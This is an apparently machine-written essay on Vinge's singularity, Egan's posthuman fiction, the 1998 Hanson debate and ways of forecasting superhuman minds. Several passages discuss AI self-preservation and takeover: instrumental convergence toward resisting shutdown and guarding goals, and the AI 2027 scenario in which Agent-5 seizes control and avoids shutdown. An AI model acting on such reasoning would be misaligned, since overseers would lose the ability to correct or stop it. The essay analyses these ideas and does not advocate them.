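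Some characters choose to become distant. Inoshiro, who has watched fleshers die, adopts an outlook that permanently ends the distress, and Yatima can no longer make Inoshiro care about the disaster. Egan shows this loss from Yatima's side. Burnham and Raven (2012) considered the complaint that Egan's posthumans are just ordinary humans in virtual reality in *Roundtable on Greg Egan*, a discussion published in the magazine *Locus*. The critic Russell Letson replied that Egan's viewpoint characters are "necessarily" those who have stayed emotionally and intellectually recognizable. Through them, readers glimpse others who have changed much more, so Egan, too, describes some characters only from outside.

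### The characters' own problems

Russell Blackford asked Egan in 2009 how he makes readers care about posthuman characters. Egan said he looks at things from the characters' perspective and asks what would worry them. In *Permutation City*, waking up as software is enough to cause them a crisis. In *Diaspora*, copying and editing minds is routine, and the characters worry about problems in theoretical physics that they might need to solve to survive a cosmic disaster. No reader has experienced either situation, but Egan thinks any reasonably empathetic person can relate to someone whose reactions make sense in the circumstances.

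Egan complained to Carlos Pavón in 1998 that some writers are so keen on characters readers can relate to that they pretend "nothing important will change". He couldn't believe that people with the power to reshape themselves would spend century after century imitating us. In the same interview he flatly contradicted Campbell's letter, saying that "there is no character or situation that it's impossible for me to write about".

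By 2009 Egan was more careful, describing himself to Blackford as "relatively conservative" about how minds will change. The characters in his novel *Incandescence* (2008) can load skills and bodies of knowledge from a huge library, but from moment to moment they think as people do now. He granted that we might struggle to relate to most people's inner lives in the future, but said "there's not much point writing a novel based on that premise".

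The two statements are compatible, since an author can decline to write a book he believes he could write. But nobody else can tell whether he declined because the book would be pointless or because it would be impossible.

His conservatism shows in *Diaspora* as well. Citizens normally think about 800 times faster than fleshers. Yatima and Inoshiro visit Atlanta in borrowed robot bodies and return 21 years later to warn its people about the radiation. At full speed, they would have lived through almost 17,000 years in between, yet they come back recognizably the same pair of friends. They may have spent some of that time paused or running slowly, but it is hard to believe that so much experience would change them so little.

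### "Get over it"

Egan's critics mostly complain of the opposite, that his characters are too remote to care about. The blogger at Kara.Reviews, a mathematician who enjoyed most of the theory in *Diaspora*, called the book "mathematical musings in four acts" and found its threats extremely distant, with nature as the only antagonist. SF Encyclopedia's *Egan, Greg* makes the milder criticism that his earlier works tended to favor explaining a concept over characterization.

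Backup copies make the problem worse, because a character who has one is hard to kill. Egan replied to Blackford that people who become software will make backups, and that readers who need characters to be as vulnerable as they are should "get over it". He gave David Conyers a better answer the same year. He thought that someone who had moved from a country with endemic violence and high infant mortality to one without them would just laugh if asked whether they felt alienated by the loss of their precious human frailty.

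This shows that a safer life can be well worth living, but not that it makes a gripping story. Karen Burnham, a physicist and engineer who wrote a book about Egan, comes closer to explaining how he holds a reader. In Science Fiction Book Club's *Interview with Karen Burnham* (2021), she said that his posthumans often have to get out of a situation by understanding it, which is hard for anyone. He also writes about domestic matters, such as whom they live with and how they raise children. She also said that after one passage near the end of *Diaspora* she felt as close as she would ever get to visualizing five dimensions.

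Burnham is better prepared for that passage than most readers, and she agreed that Egan's writing is too difficult for some. But she reported that, as of 2012, his books about hard physics had sold better than his more humanistic near-future ones. Some readers evidently do care about posthuman lives, contrary to the claim that nobody would. They may care because the characters are still so much like people. In the roundtable, the writer Paul Graham Raven accepted that Egan's posthumans are humanlike and defended the choice, arguing that readers would find them unrelatable if they were any more alien.

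### Shown or assumed?

*Diaspora* refutes the claim that nobody can depict a posthuman world. Its citizens have no bodies, can copy themselves and rewrite their own values, and think hundreds of times faster than we do. In Vinge's terms they are at least weakly superhuman, and Egan shows a whole society of them. They barely notice their speed, because they all run at about the same rate and conversations between them feel normal.

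But the novel cannot show that there are no minds beyond the ones it depicts. A human author can give characters only thoughts that a human can have, so the characters would be intelligible whether or not Egan's threshold exists. Egan had also decided not to write about people whose inner lives we couldn't relate to, so his success with the characters he did write about is no evidence about the people he left out.

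Egan's fiction draws on his theory that minds above the threshold differ only in speed and memory. In *Schild's Ladder* (2002), the characters know this as an established result. It serves much the same purpose as Vinge's Zones, but it prevents strongly superhuman minds from existing at all, while the Zones only keep them away from the heroes. Egan suspects that something like his law is true, whereas Vinge called the Zones a fiction.

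If Egan is wrong, *Diaspora* is still a plausible picture of the posthumans who stayed near our level, but it leaves out their more advanced relatives. A civilization in *Incandescence* called the Aloof hints at what those relatives might look like. The Aloof occupy the center of the galaxy, politely turn visitors back and never explain themselves. On Egan's theory they could explain themselves if they wanted to, but a reader who did not know the theory might take them for Vinge's Powers.

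### Captives and chatbots

Egan has also written about AI from the human side. In *Crystal Nights* (Egan, 2008), a billionaire named Daniel Cliff uses an extraordinarily fast processor to evolve intelligent, crab-like creatures called Phites in a simulated world. The AI researcher he most wants to hire refuses, because evolution works through failure and death. Cliff goes ahead anyway, deleting millions of Phites at a time and starving whole tribes to make the rest cleverer. When they develop language, he finds that they talk about grief. He makes them immortal, stops them from having children because the computer has no room, and sets software to steer their culture.

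The Phites then learn to improve their own brains, and the improved ones speak a language that Cliff's software can't decode. A dozen extra linguists spend six months on it and make no progress. His chief engineer, Lucien, warns that humans may have no equivalent for half of its concepts.

Egan doesn't believe in such a wall, and he gives this apparent one ordinary causes. The Phites improved their brains through thousands of small experiments on one another and wrote down very little of what they learned. They can also think millions of times faster than their keepers. They eventually discover enough physics to make a small universe and escape into it with their computers. Lucien guesses that they were only forty or fifty years ahead of human physics and expects people to catch up. The plot is close to Vinge's thought experiment about a fast mind and its slow jailers. As with Vinge's prisoner,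 speed explains the Phites better than a superior kind of mind does.

Only one improved Phite, Primo, speaks at any length, and he uses the old language. He asks why Cliff didn't wait for a bigger machine, or leave the task to his grandchildren. Anyone could have thought of these questions, and the researcher who turned down the job thought of roughly the same ones. Egan makes Primo impressive by having him see at once what Cliff has spent twenty years avoiding.

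Egan is mainly interested here in what people might do to software minds. He had told O'Keeffe ten years earlier that people might create conscious software before they knew it and make it suffer. In later stories, such as "Bit Players" (2014) and "Instantiation" (2019), software characters trapped in games try to escape. He is much more skeptical of the idea of an AI that rewrites itself until it is effectively omnipotent. He told Blackford that Vinge and others had written enjoyable fiction about it, but that people who thought it overwhelmingly likely were "waving their hands at close to the speed of light".

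He returned to those people in "Death and the Gorgon", which *Asimov's Science Fiction* published in early 2024. Beth, a sheriff in Colorado, investigates a charity called Optimized Giving, which satirizes the part of the effective altruism movement that worries about the very long-term future and superhuman AI. Her deputy, Ken, is devoted to Sherlock, a police chatbot. While Ken is undercover as a terminally ill supporter, with Sherlock supplying his lines, his contact tells him to inject himself with a deadly virus. Sherlock predicts that the supporter would go ahead, so Ken injects himself. The prediction may well be right about the supporter, but Sherlock has no real understanding of what will happen to Ken.

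A chatbot of 2024 could believably fail this way, and the failure sharply illustrates the difference between imitating a character and understanding a situation. It is weak evidence about what later machines could do. The story contains no superhuman mind, and its closing line mocks those who expect one.

Egan has said little about AI since then, at least on his own website. *Greg Egan's Home Page*, which he revised in April 2026, lists new stories from 2025 and 2026. On it, he asks visitors not to send him "slabs of text disgorged by chatbots" for comment.

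## What can forecasts say about a world run by smarter minds?

Vinge's claim that things are unknowable past the singularity applies in full to forecasters, because they have to be right about the real future, whereas Egan could invent the polises of *Diaspora*.

The claim got its most thorough examination in 1998, when the economist Robin Hanson organized a debate about it. He wrote in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that people had had thousands of conversations about the singularity, but rarely stayed on one topic long enough to examine it. He invited 34 people to comment, including I. J. Good and Hans Moravec. Thirteen did, Vinge replied to them, and the argument continued for two weeks on the Extropians mailing list.

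### The 1998 debate

In "Singularity and Predictability", published in *Comments on Vinge's Singularity* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out that Vinge had combined three ideas: that progress will become extremely fast, that superintelligence will arrive, and that nobody can predict what follows. The first two could both come true in a world that people had partly foreseen.

Bostrom thought that calling the world after a singularity unpredictable was a very strong claim, because it means nobody could ever know anything about that world. People who believed it would have no reason to try to make the singularity go well, since they couldn't anticipate the effects of their actions. That is discouraging, but it doesn't show that the claim is false. Bostrom's predictions were a better response. He expected a superintelligence to spread through space in all directions at a substantial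 fraction of the speed of light. If several independent minds competed, he expected some of their behavior to be predictable from economics.

If every civilization that reached its singularity spread through space as Bostrom predicts, astronomers might expect to see signs of one, but they have seen none. Vinge had suggested that such civilizations are too weird for us to interact with, but in his replies he conceded that the lack of signs would make more sense if intelligent species tend to destroy themselves. Bostrom's prediction could still be right if civilizations that reach a singularity are very rare or very far away.

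Hanson rejected the comparison between humans and goldfish on the grounds that people can think abstractly, and Egan later made much the same argument. Hanson added that groups understand things that none of their members do, so the limits of one brain need not limit what humanity can work out. If people need new concepts to describe new kinds of minds, they can develop them, as they had recently done with quantum computers. He described a view that "just fades into a fog of possibilities, as usual", rather than one that ends at Vinge's wall.

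He also complained that the word "unknowable" had stopped a great many clever people from thinking past a certain point. Vinge's fans regularly rebuked anyone who tried, he said, and he asked Vinge to rebuke the fans.

Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson, and defended only the mild claim that progress in a superhuman world would be different in kind from past progress and less knowable. He still intuitively favored the strong claim, but he increasingly found a "more level-headed view" plausible, in which the self-aware part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a person's but would sit on top of vastly better unconscious faculties. Such a mind would resemble a human being with extraordinarily good intuition. This makes it easier to imagine, though a forecaster would still have to anticipate what its intuition would produce.

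Hanson then gave up, writing "O.K. Uncle" in one of the emails by Finney and colleagues. He had concluded that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes will come with superhuman minds. Hanson had more or less won on forecasting, because a future that is merely less knowable can still be forecast to some extent, though neither man had worked out how far.

### What insects get right

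Hal Finney, a programmer, made the best start on that question by examining Vinge's kind of comparison more carefully than Vinge had. Butterflies understand nothing about people, but they avoid large animals, which keeps some of them from being caught by people. Lice and cockroaches thrive in human company. Insects' behavior fits ours quite well in the few respects that matter to them. Finney concluded that people might similarly predict simple things about posthumans without coming close to understanding their thoughts.

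One weakness of the comparison is that a butterfly's instinct works because evolution tested it on large animals for millions of years. It doesn't help against a truck, and nobody has tested any human rule of thumb on a superhuman mind. Forecasters therefore need grounds that don't depend on experience with such minds or on matching their thoughts. At least four are available: the laws of physics, goals that almost any agent would pursue as means to its other goals, competition, and conditions fixed before the singularity.

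### Sixteen years to the Sun

Light takes 499 seconds to travel the roughly 149.6 million kilometers from the Sun to the Earth. A mind running a million times faster than a human one would experience that time as 499 million seconds, or nearly 16 years. If it sent a question across that distance, it would experience a wait of almost 32 years for the answer.

Intelligence cannot shorten the time signals take to travel. If half of such a mind were near the Earth and the other half near the Sun, each half would change a great deal before it heard from the other. They would be more like two people who exchange letters a few times in their lives than like one person thinking.

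The same arithmetic gives a rough maximum size for a fast mind. Suppose its parts must be able to signal one another within a tenth of a second, by the mind's own clock, to work as a unit. At a million times human speed, that is a ten-millionth of a second, in which light travels 30 meters, so the mind would have to fit inside a large building. A mind the size of the Earth would be much too big, because light takes about 0.04 seconds to cross the Earth's diameter, which the mind would experience as almost 12 hours.

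A mind could stretch from the Earth to the Sun if it thought slowly enough. For the delay between its parts to feel like the same tenth of a second, it would have to run about 5,000 times slower than a person, taking 83 minutes to think what a person thinks in one second. So a mind must be small to be fast. Minds could merge quickly, as Vinge imagined, only if they were close together, and a civilization of fast minds across the solar system would have to manage without up-to-date news. These forecasts about a superhuman society don't require guessing what its members think.

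Unknown physics could still overturn these forecasts. In 1862 the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, calculated that the Sun had almost certainly not been shining for 500 million years, because no source of energy he knew of could have kept it going that long. The Sun is about 4.6 billion years old and runs on nuclear fusion, which nobody had discovered yet. If Popper was right that nobody can predict the content of a discovery, no forecaster can rule out another surprise of this kind.

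In a 1998 comment, the physicist and science fiction writer Gregory Benford was confident that posthumans would not fly faster than light. Vinge replied that some supposedly immutable barriers "may simply be misconceptions on our part". The light-speed limit is more secure than Kelvin's estimate of the Sun's age, however, because physicists have tested it directly for over a century, whereas Kelvin had to assume that he knew every important source of energy. Under relativity, a faster-than-light signal would also let people send messages into the past.

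A more ordinary weakness is that physics mostly rules things out. It implies that no fast mind spread across the solar system will think as one, but we can't use it to predict whether any mind will want to live near the Sun.

### Park benches

Forecasters can try to predict what superhuman minds will want by looking for goals that help achieve many other goals. In his comment, Bostrom imagined a superintelligence whose only purpose is to turn the matter of the universe into as many park benches as possible. He meant to show that great intelligence need not lead to worthy goals. The example also illustrates the idea that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue many of the same intermediate goals. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro developed this idea in 2008, and Bostrom later named it instrumental convergence.

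The bench maker needs matter and energy. It also needs to continue existing, because nobody else is likely to finish the benches, and to keep its present goal, because a later version with the goal of making tables would make fewer benches. A machine with the goal of proving theorems would need almost the same things. An observer who didn't know which of these goals a machine had could therefore predict that it would gather resources and resist being switched off. This goes beyond Vingean uncertainty, in which the observer knows the goal. The same reasoning supports Bostrom's prediction about space, since more matter would help with nearly any large project.

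But some goals need few resources. A machine whose goal is to make a hundred benches has little use for Jupiter's material, although it might collect spare resources to be sure of making all hundred. Other machines might have goals that cover how they get things as well as what they get, and that rule out taking what belongs to someone else.

Forecasters may also be wrong about which resources superhuman minds would find useful. Vinge suggested in 1998 that such minds might prefer the surface of a neutron star, where they could exchange data faster. Forecasters who correctly predicted that they would compete for resources would then be wrong to expect a fight over the Earth.

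A deeper difficulty is that self-preservation requires a fairly stable self. In a short 1996 essay that Vinge attached to his replies, billions of minds merge and separate as their work requires. A mind that expects to dissolve next week as part of its normal work may not defend its existence very hard, though it could still defend its goals if those outlast it.

### Who leaves more copies

Competition can make a forecast come true even if no mind intends the result. Suppose two kinds of software mind copy themselves, and one kind leaves 1 percent more copies in each generation. If that kind starts with one member for every thousand of the other, it will outnumber the other by about 21 to 1 after a thousand generations. A forecaster can calculate this without knowing what either kind thinks about, and software might go through that many generations quickly.

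The calculation doesn't show which traits give a mind the advantage. Forecasters can guess only at very general ones, such as being cheap to run and willing to be copied, because the world would be full of technology that people haven't invented. There may also be no competition. Bostrom suspected that a single power might take control, and it could stop anyone else from making copies.

Competition could also be much gentler than people expect from watching animals. Vinge's 1996 essay compares posthumans with bacteria, which pass genes between very different types, and with companies, whose knowledge often survives their failure. In both cases, the losers contribute to later solutions. If superhuman minds competed like this, selection would still work on their ideas and methods, but a forecaster who predicted a fight to the death would be badly wrong.

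In the emails, Damien Sullivan argued that the markets and firms of the West are already superhuman, since no single person fully understands a Boeing 747. Economists can still forecast a few things about firms, which somewhat supports Hanson. But a firm's customers and managers want things that other people can understand, and forecasters would lose that advantage after a singularity.

### What people settle beforehand

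People will build the first superhuman minds, or become them, so forecasters can study what those people want. Bostrom called his version of this idea the track hypothesis. A superintelligence with its makers' values would have the power to rearrange the world to fit those values. Each set of values that influential people might plausibly hold would therefore lead to its own end state, as a railroad track leads to a station. Forecasters who listed the likely values would have a fairly short list of possible futures.

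This could fail in several ways, and Bostrom saw most of them. The makers might build in the wrong values by accident. Bostrom thought competent makers would avoid this serious mistake, but he and many other researchers later came to think that avoiding it is very hard. The makers might also not know what their own values require. Someone who wants as much pleasure as possible in the universe still has to work out which arrangement of matter would contain the most. Even a correct forecast might not convey what it would be like to live in such a world, and Bostrom accepted that posthumans could be as incomprehensible to us in this sense as we are to goldfish. A small accident, such as which laboratory finishes a month ahead, could also determine which of two very different futures follows.

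Other fixed conditions are more mundane and more reliable. For at least a short while after the singularity, the new minds would have to run on chips and power stations that people had already built, in known locations. Forecasts based on these conditions become less reliable as the minds replace that infrastructure.

### Where the scenarios stop

Hanson said in 1998 that people would probably begin to upload themselves and speed up within a century. He worked out the consequences in *The Age of Em* (2016), where he calls uploads "ems". He argues that if anyone can cheaply copy a skilled worker, competition will push wages down to roughly the cost of running another copy. Most ems are therefore copies of a few hundred exceptionally productive people, and they spend most of their time at work. Hanson also forecasts their cities, their friendships and how they swear.

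A typical em in the book thinks about a thousand times faster than a person. Hanson guesses that the age of ems might last only a calendar year or two, which such an em would experience as one or two thousand years. He makes little attempt to describe what comes after. In Vinge's terms, ems are only weakly superhuman, so Hanson's detailed forecast stops roughly where Vinge's wall would begin.

The book's forecast also depends on uploads arriving before other powerful AI. In 2026 nobody can upload a person, while machines that are not copies of anyone already prove theorems and write software. The book remains a good example of how much can be inferred from copying, speed and human motives, but the world it describes now looks much less likely to come next.

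In his essay "Machines of Loving Grace" (2024), Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, imagines "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" and asks how much the extra intelligence would help. Cells would still take time to grow, data might be missing, chaotic systems would stay unpredictable, and people could be slow to accept new things. Allowing for these limits, he guesses that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10. His estimate avoids Popper's difficulty because it doesn't require knowing what any of the discoveries will be.

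His essay becomes vaguer when it reaches the economy. Once machines can do everything more cheaply than people, he thinks society will need a new and stranger arrangement, which nobody has yet envisioned well. He relies on limits outside the machines, in bodies, laboratories and governments. Those limits help predict progress in medicine, where a drug still has to work in a patient, but they are much less useful for predicting an economy in which machines make most of the decisions.

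*AI 2027* (April 2025), by Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, continues its forecast through the singularity. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had tried to do this in a 2021 forecast called "What 2026 Looks Like", which Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* described as a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable" history of the years that followed. He had meant to continue to human-level AI and beyond, but stopped at 2026. When the AI Futures Project released the new scenario, he admitted that he had "chickened out".

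*AI 2027* follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, and successive versions of its AI. Its entries cover several months each at first, then one month each in 2027. By September, 300,000 copies of Agent-4, a superhuman AI researcher, work at about 50 times human thinking speed, so they get through a year of work every week. Separate forecasts of computing power, security and the speed of research support this part of the story. The story then splits in two, depending on whether officials let OpenBrain keep using Agent-4.

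In the darker ending, Agent-5 takes over, and the entries soon cover whole years. The scenario still describes many events, including a treaty, a robot economy and a secret biological attack that kills nearly everyone in 2030, but it explains less. Readers learn how many copies of Agent-4 exist and how fast they run, but they learn about Agent-5 mostly from what it achieves. It gathers resources, avoids being shut down, and pursues values that went wrong in training. These forecasts rest on instrumental convergence and conditions fixed beforehand. The particular treaty and weapon are human inventions, and there is no reason to think a superhuman mind would choose them.

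AI 2027 says in a note that its forecast is much better grounded through 2026 than afterwards, when AI's effects on the world start to compound. It also compares the task to predicting the course of a third world war, but with even less help from past cases.

Their revisions since then have mostly concerned the date:

- In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo, in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. They raised this to about 75 percent in July.
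- In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028.
- In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, shortened the team's forecasts slightly.
- In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expected AI to surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed it down.

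The last change followed an estimate by the evaluator METR that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated from those figures that the research speedup from AI was five months ahead of the scenario, though none of this affects how believable Agent-5 is.

### Eighteen months of forecasts

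Most forecasters have been too cautious about progress towards a singularity. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions about AI, including his own. Superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

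| What people forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics (Todd) | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test (Todd) | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic (superforecasters) | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
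| AI solves an open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | About 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd gave AI only a 7 percent chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027. But most of the forecasters correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now.

These results offer little support for Vinge, even though they show people failing to see a year and a half ahead, because they concern the period before his wall, when people still run the companies and set the tests. Todd was also in the position of Vinge's Mark Twain rather than the dog, since he could explain his mistakes. He had been unsure whether a faster trend that began in 2024 would last, and he hadn't fully appreciated that a rise from 2 to 4 percent on a test can represent as much progress as one from 10 to 20. Once he corrected both errors, his forecasts improved.

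Perfect scores would not have counted against Vinge either, since a forecaster who got every date right might still have no idea what happens next. The record matters mainly to forecasts that depend on timing. Experts often misjudged the last 18 months, which is a reason to be wary of Amodei's estimate of 5 to 10 years, but not a reason to doubt that sunlight takes 499 seconds to reach the Earth.

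Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. Questions about life after the singularity are conditional, such as what superhuman minds will do if they arrive. Alexander's list of open research questions begins with whether AI can make conditional forecasts well. Practice on conditional questions about elections and stock markets may help, because some of the conditions come true every year and people can then check the forecasts, though there is no past singularity to practice on.

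## Does the claim explain familiar futures, or excuse them?

Forecasts become vague past the singularity, and people who imagine the future often fill in the details from the present. Their characters marry, vote, commute and worry about money much as people do now. Vinge's claim might explain these familiar futures, if authors write about the present because they can't see past superhuman intelligence. It might also excuse them, if the present is a reasonable substitute for what authors can't foresee. Either could be true without the other, since one author might fall back on the present for a bad reason, while another who has never heard of Vinge might have a good one.

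### Cigars in the galactic empire

Vinge's wall probably didn't make familiar futures common, because they were common long before his 1983 column, and most writers took superhuman minds seriously only after it, if at all. Isaac Asimov began his *Foundation* stories in 1942 and modeled their galactic empire on Edward Gibbon's history of the fall of Rome. The stories are set thousands of years from now, but their politicians smoke cigars and read newspapers. In the cartoon series *The Jetsons* (1962), George Jetson flies to work, but he still has a bad-tempered boss, and his wife runs the home.

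Complaints about such futures also predate Vinge's column. In *Terrible Angels*, Broderick (2012) recalls that the engineer and writer G. Harry Stine published an article called "Science Fiction Is Too Conservative" in 1961, repeated the complaint in 1985, and made it again when Broderick asked for his view in 1996. Broderick also notes that Stine's own projections had been wildly optimistic and wrong, so a bolder future is not necessarily more accurate.

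A defender of the causal claim could answer that the wall affected writers before anyone had described it. Asimov was writing about robots in the 1940s but kept them out of the original *Foundation* stories, perhaps because clever machines would have spoiled a plot about human politics. This is possible, though it doesn't explain why his characters still smoke cigars. But if the wall could influence writers unnoticed in 1942, the claim no longer predicts when familiar futures should appear, so their history can't test it.

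Vinge's idea might still have made familiar futures more common. In 2004, Popular Science's *Is Science Fiction About to Go Blind?* reported a "crisis of confidence" in the genre, with most recent stories taking the form of fantasy. The British novelist Paul McAuley, quoted in Crooked Timber's *More on Sociology and Science Fiction* (2010), complained that writers had retreated into "pleasant little pulpish daydreams" in which starships easily cross the galaxy, a guy can turn a profit, and individuals can still change history. The timing roughly fits the claim that Vinge's idea was a cause, but McAuley blamed a wish for comfort, not a failure to see ahead. The turn to fantasy doesn't support the claim much either, because those writers had given up on depicting the future rather than made it resemble the present.

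Other writers responded to Vinge by making their futures stranger. In *The Punchbowl and the Fishbowl*, a chapter of *Singularities* (2013), Raulerson writes that most science fiction writers seem to share Vinge's unease about extrapolation, and names many who have worked on the problem since the mid-1990s, including Stross, Egan, Cory Doctorow and Ken MacLeod. Stephens (2015), in *The Technological Singularity*, argues that the idea of a singularity gave writers a flexible metaphor for present concerns rather than killing the genre.

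Broderick's essay describes a different effect on science fiction. He pictures technology as a series of S-shaped curves, each taking over as the one before levels off, that together rise ever faster. If that is right, he says, writers have no regular pattern to extend and no knowable Chernobyl to deplore in advance, "Merely—opacity." Science fiction would then lose one of its traditional jobs, warning people about particular disasters. Broderick compares what lies beyond to the terrible angel of the poet Rainer Maria Rilke, a being too great for people to bear. But he thinks authors can still tell stories about "the runaway ride up the slope", which is roughly where Vinge told them to stop. If writers took this advice, there would be more stories about the approach to a singularity, rather than more stories about distant futures where people live much as they do now.

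### When nothing blocks the view

If the causal claim is right, authors who leave superhuman minds out of the future should be able to see further and write stranger societies. Frank Herbert banned thinking machines from *Dune*, but its society is a familiar one, with dukes, an emperor and arranged marriages. Ursula K. Le Guin's *The Left Hand of Darkness* (1969) fits the prediction better, since it has no superhuman intelligence and its people have no fixed sex. But Le Guin created their society by asking how such people would live, and she could have asked the same question in a novel with a superhuman computer in it. *Blood Music*, *Accelerando* and *Diaspora* all contain minds beyond the human level, and they are much stranger than most science fiction.

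According to Duke (2012), in *Karl Schroeder on Science Fiction's Prediction Skills (w/ a Side of Pinker)*, the Canadian novelist Karl Schroeder complained that science fiction imagines new technology, or social change in isolation, but rarely imagines changes in government or violence. The difficulty of imagining superhuman minds can't explain this gap. Schroeder relied on Steven Pinker's *The Better Angels of Our Nature*, which argues that violence has declined greatly over history. If Pinker is right, ordinary humans made that change, and writers could have extended the trend without reaching Vinge's wall, but most did not.

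If the causal claim is right, writers who reject the wall should also write stranger worlds than those who accept it. Egan rejects it and wrote *Diaspora*, which is about the best support the claim has. But Jo Walton, who called the singularity kooky, has mostly written fantasy and alternate history. Vinge believed in the wall more firmly than almost anyone, yet in *A Fire Upon the Deep* he invented aliens who each consist of several doglike bodies sharing one mind. A writer's interest in strange minds seems to matter more than whether the writer thinks people can understand them.

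The wall did shape some of Vinge's own work, most obviously the Zones. But this is evidence about only one unusually worried author, and the galaxy he invented was not very familiar.

All this evidence is weak, because it comes from a dozen or so well-known books, which people remember partly because many readers liked them, and because there is no agreed measure of how familiar a future is. Anthologies are poor samples too. *The Rapture of the Nerds by Charles Stross and Cory Doctorow*, a review in the Los Angeles Review of Books, found that surprisingly few stories in the 2012 singularity collection *Digital Rapture* conveyed how alien a world after the singularity would be. But the reviewer also pointed out that money and logistics come first in deciding what goes into an anthology.

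A better test would be to take stories at random from each year's magazines, remove the dates, and ask readers how closely each world resembled the present. If Vinge's wall is an important cause of familiar futures, the resemblance should increase after 1983, especially in stories by authors who accepted his argument.

### Readers, publishers and leftover futures

The demands of storytelling may explain most of the familiarity. In a 1990 passage quoted on Overcoming Bias, the physicist and science fiction writer John Cramer listed several reasons why good stories make bad prophecies. A technology that can do anything ruins the suspense. Readers get lost if too much has changed. A novelist has to follow a small group, though real revolutions involve thousands of important people. Finally, characters can't be much more intelligent than the writer. Only this last reason is Vinge's, and the others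 would apply equally to a future in which nobody built a superhuman mind.

In a column that the Lifeboat Foundation reproduces, Doctorow argues that danger, happiness and sadness would mean something so different after the singularity that people today would not recognize what makes a good yarn. He has written such stories anyway, often with Stross, and says they have the same relation to futurism "as romance novels do to love". On this view, a writer who knew exactly what a posthuman world would be like might still leave most of it out because readers wouldn't feel anything. Egan's success with characters who worry about physics suggests that Doctorow is too pessimistic about readers, but a publisher might reasonably bet that he is right.

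Publishers could therefore keep published futures familiar by rejecting strange ones, even if authors wrote them. This is plausible, but the evidence is mostly indirect because critics rarely see rejected manuscripts. Anyone with access to a publisher's records could easily check by comparing the novels it bought with those it rejected.

Some writers think that science fiction is about the present. The American novelist N. K. Jemisin told Nautilus that the genre "prides itself on being visionary" but ends up examining whatever its authors are working through now. In an essay on stories from the magazine *Asimov's Science Fiction*, Judith Berman argued that they expressed the anxieties of baby boomers who no longer felt in control of society or their own lives. In one story, an old man is famous for having suggested in his youth that society slow down technological change, though nobody followed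 his advice. If Berman is right, younger authors should write less backward-looking futures, even if they find a post-singularity world just as hard to imagine. Vinge's explanation doesn't predict that difference.

Authors also inherit futures from one another. In William Gibson's story "The Gernsback Continuum" (1981), a man photographing buildings from the 1930s begins to see the future their designers expected. Programmable Mutter's *We need to escape the Gernsback Continuum* describes that future's vast art-deco cities, gleaming ziggurats and air-cars. The man gets rid of the visions by immersing himself in the seediest parts of the real present. Broderick opens "Terrible Angels" similarly, comparing the clean kitchens and electric railroads of that imagined future with the last Space Shuttle on its way to a museum. Unlike the other explanations, inheritance accounts for why a galactic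 empire in a novel today often looks less like the author's society than like Asimov's empire, which itself looked like Rome.

### Jameson's answer

The American literary critic Fredric Jameson published a more ambitious explanation in July 1982, six months before Vinge's column. In *Progress Versus Utopia*, Jameson (1982) argued that science fiction's deepest purpose is to dramatize "our incapacity to imagine the future". He blamed the limits that a society places on what its members can think, and did not mention superhuman minds. He said that even very talented authors cannot escape these limits.

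Jameson began with the historical novel. The Hungarian critic Georg Lukács had argued that it appeared in the early nineteenth century, with Walter Scott, because people had discovered that the past was different from the present. In Jameson's account, the historical novel was losing its vitality by the time Jules Verne began to publish, and science fiction took its place, expressing a new sense of the future. Jameson rejected the view, common in 1982, that such stories help readers get used to rapid change. One of his reasons was that science fiction's gleaming automated cities had gone out of date and become "the future of one moment of what is now our own past".

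Jameson thought the stories were more useful for making the present look strange. People are too used to their own surroundings to notice them. A reader who has spent a few hours in a world where supermarkets are ancient ruins may then see the local supermarket as something that began at a certain time and will end. Asimov's empires do this as well as an accurate forecast would, since readers only need a future from which to look back on the present. If Jameson is right, a familiar future isn't necessarily a failed attempt at a strange one.

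Jameson's most detailed example is *Andromeda*, a Soviet novel by Ivan Efremov from the late 1950s. Efremov describes a peaceful, classless world in which people live in cities along warm coasts and electric trains circle the planet. An administrator falls into a deep depression and recovers by doing physical labor at an isolated ocean laboratory. His successor causes a fatal accident through ambition and goes to an island for offenders. Jameson concludes that the psychiatric hospital and the prison have come back under other names. Efremov's future had no superhuman minds to make it hard to imagine, and he could change human beings however he liked, but he still reproduced institutions he knew.

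Jameson attributes the limits on imagining the future to society, while Vinge attributes them to human intelligence, and evidence could help settle the disagreement. If Jameson is right, authors in different societies should have different blind spots and should easily see some of each other's, whereas if Vinge is right, authors everywhere should fail in the same place. Jameson suggests something like the first pattern when he says that a Soviet novel full of official ideology may seem truly utopian to an American. Efremov's novel supports Jameson, though it is only one book, and both kinds of limit could exist.

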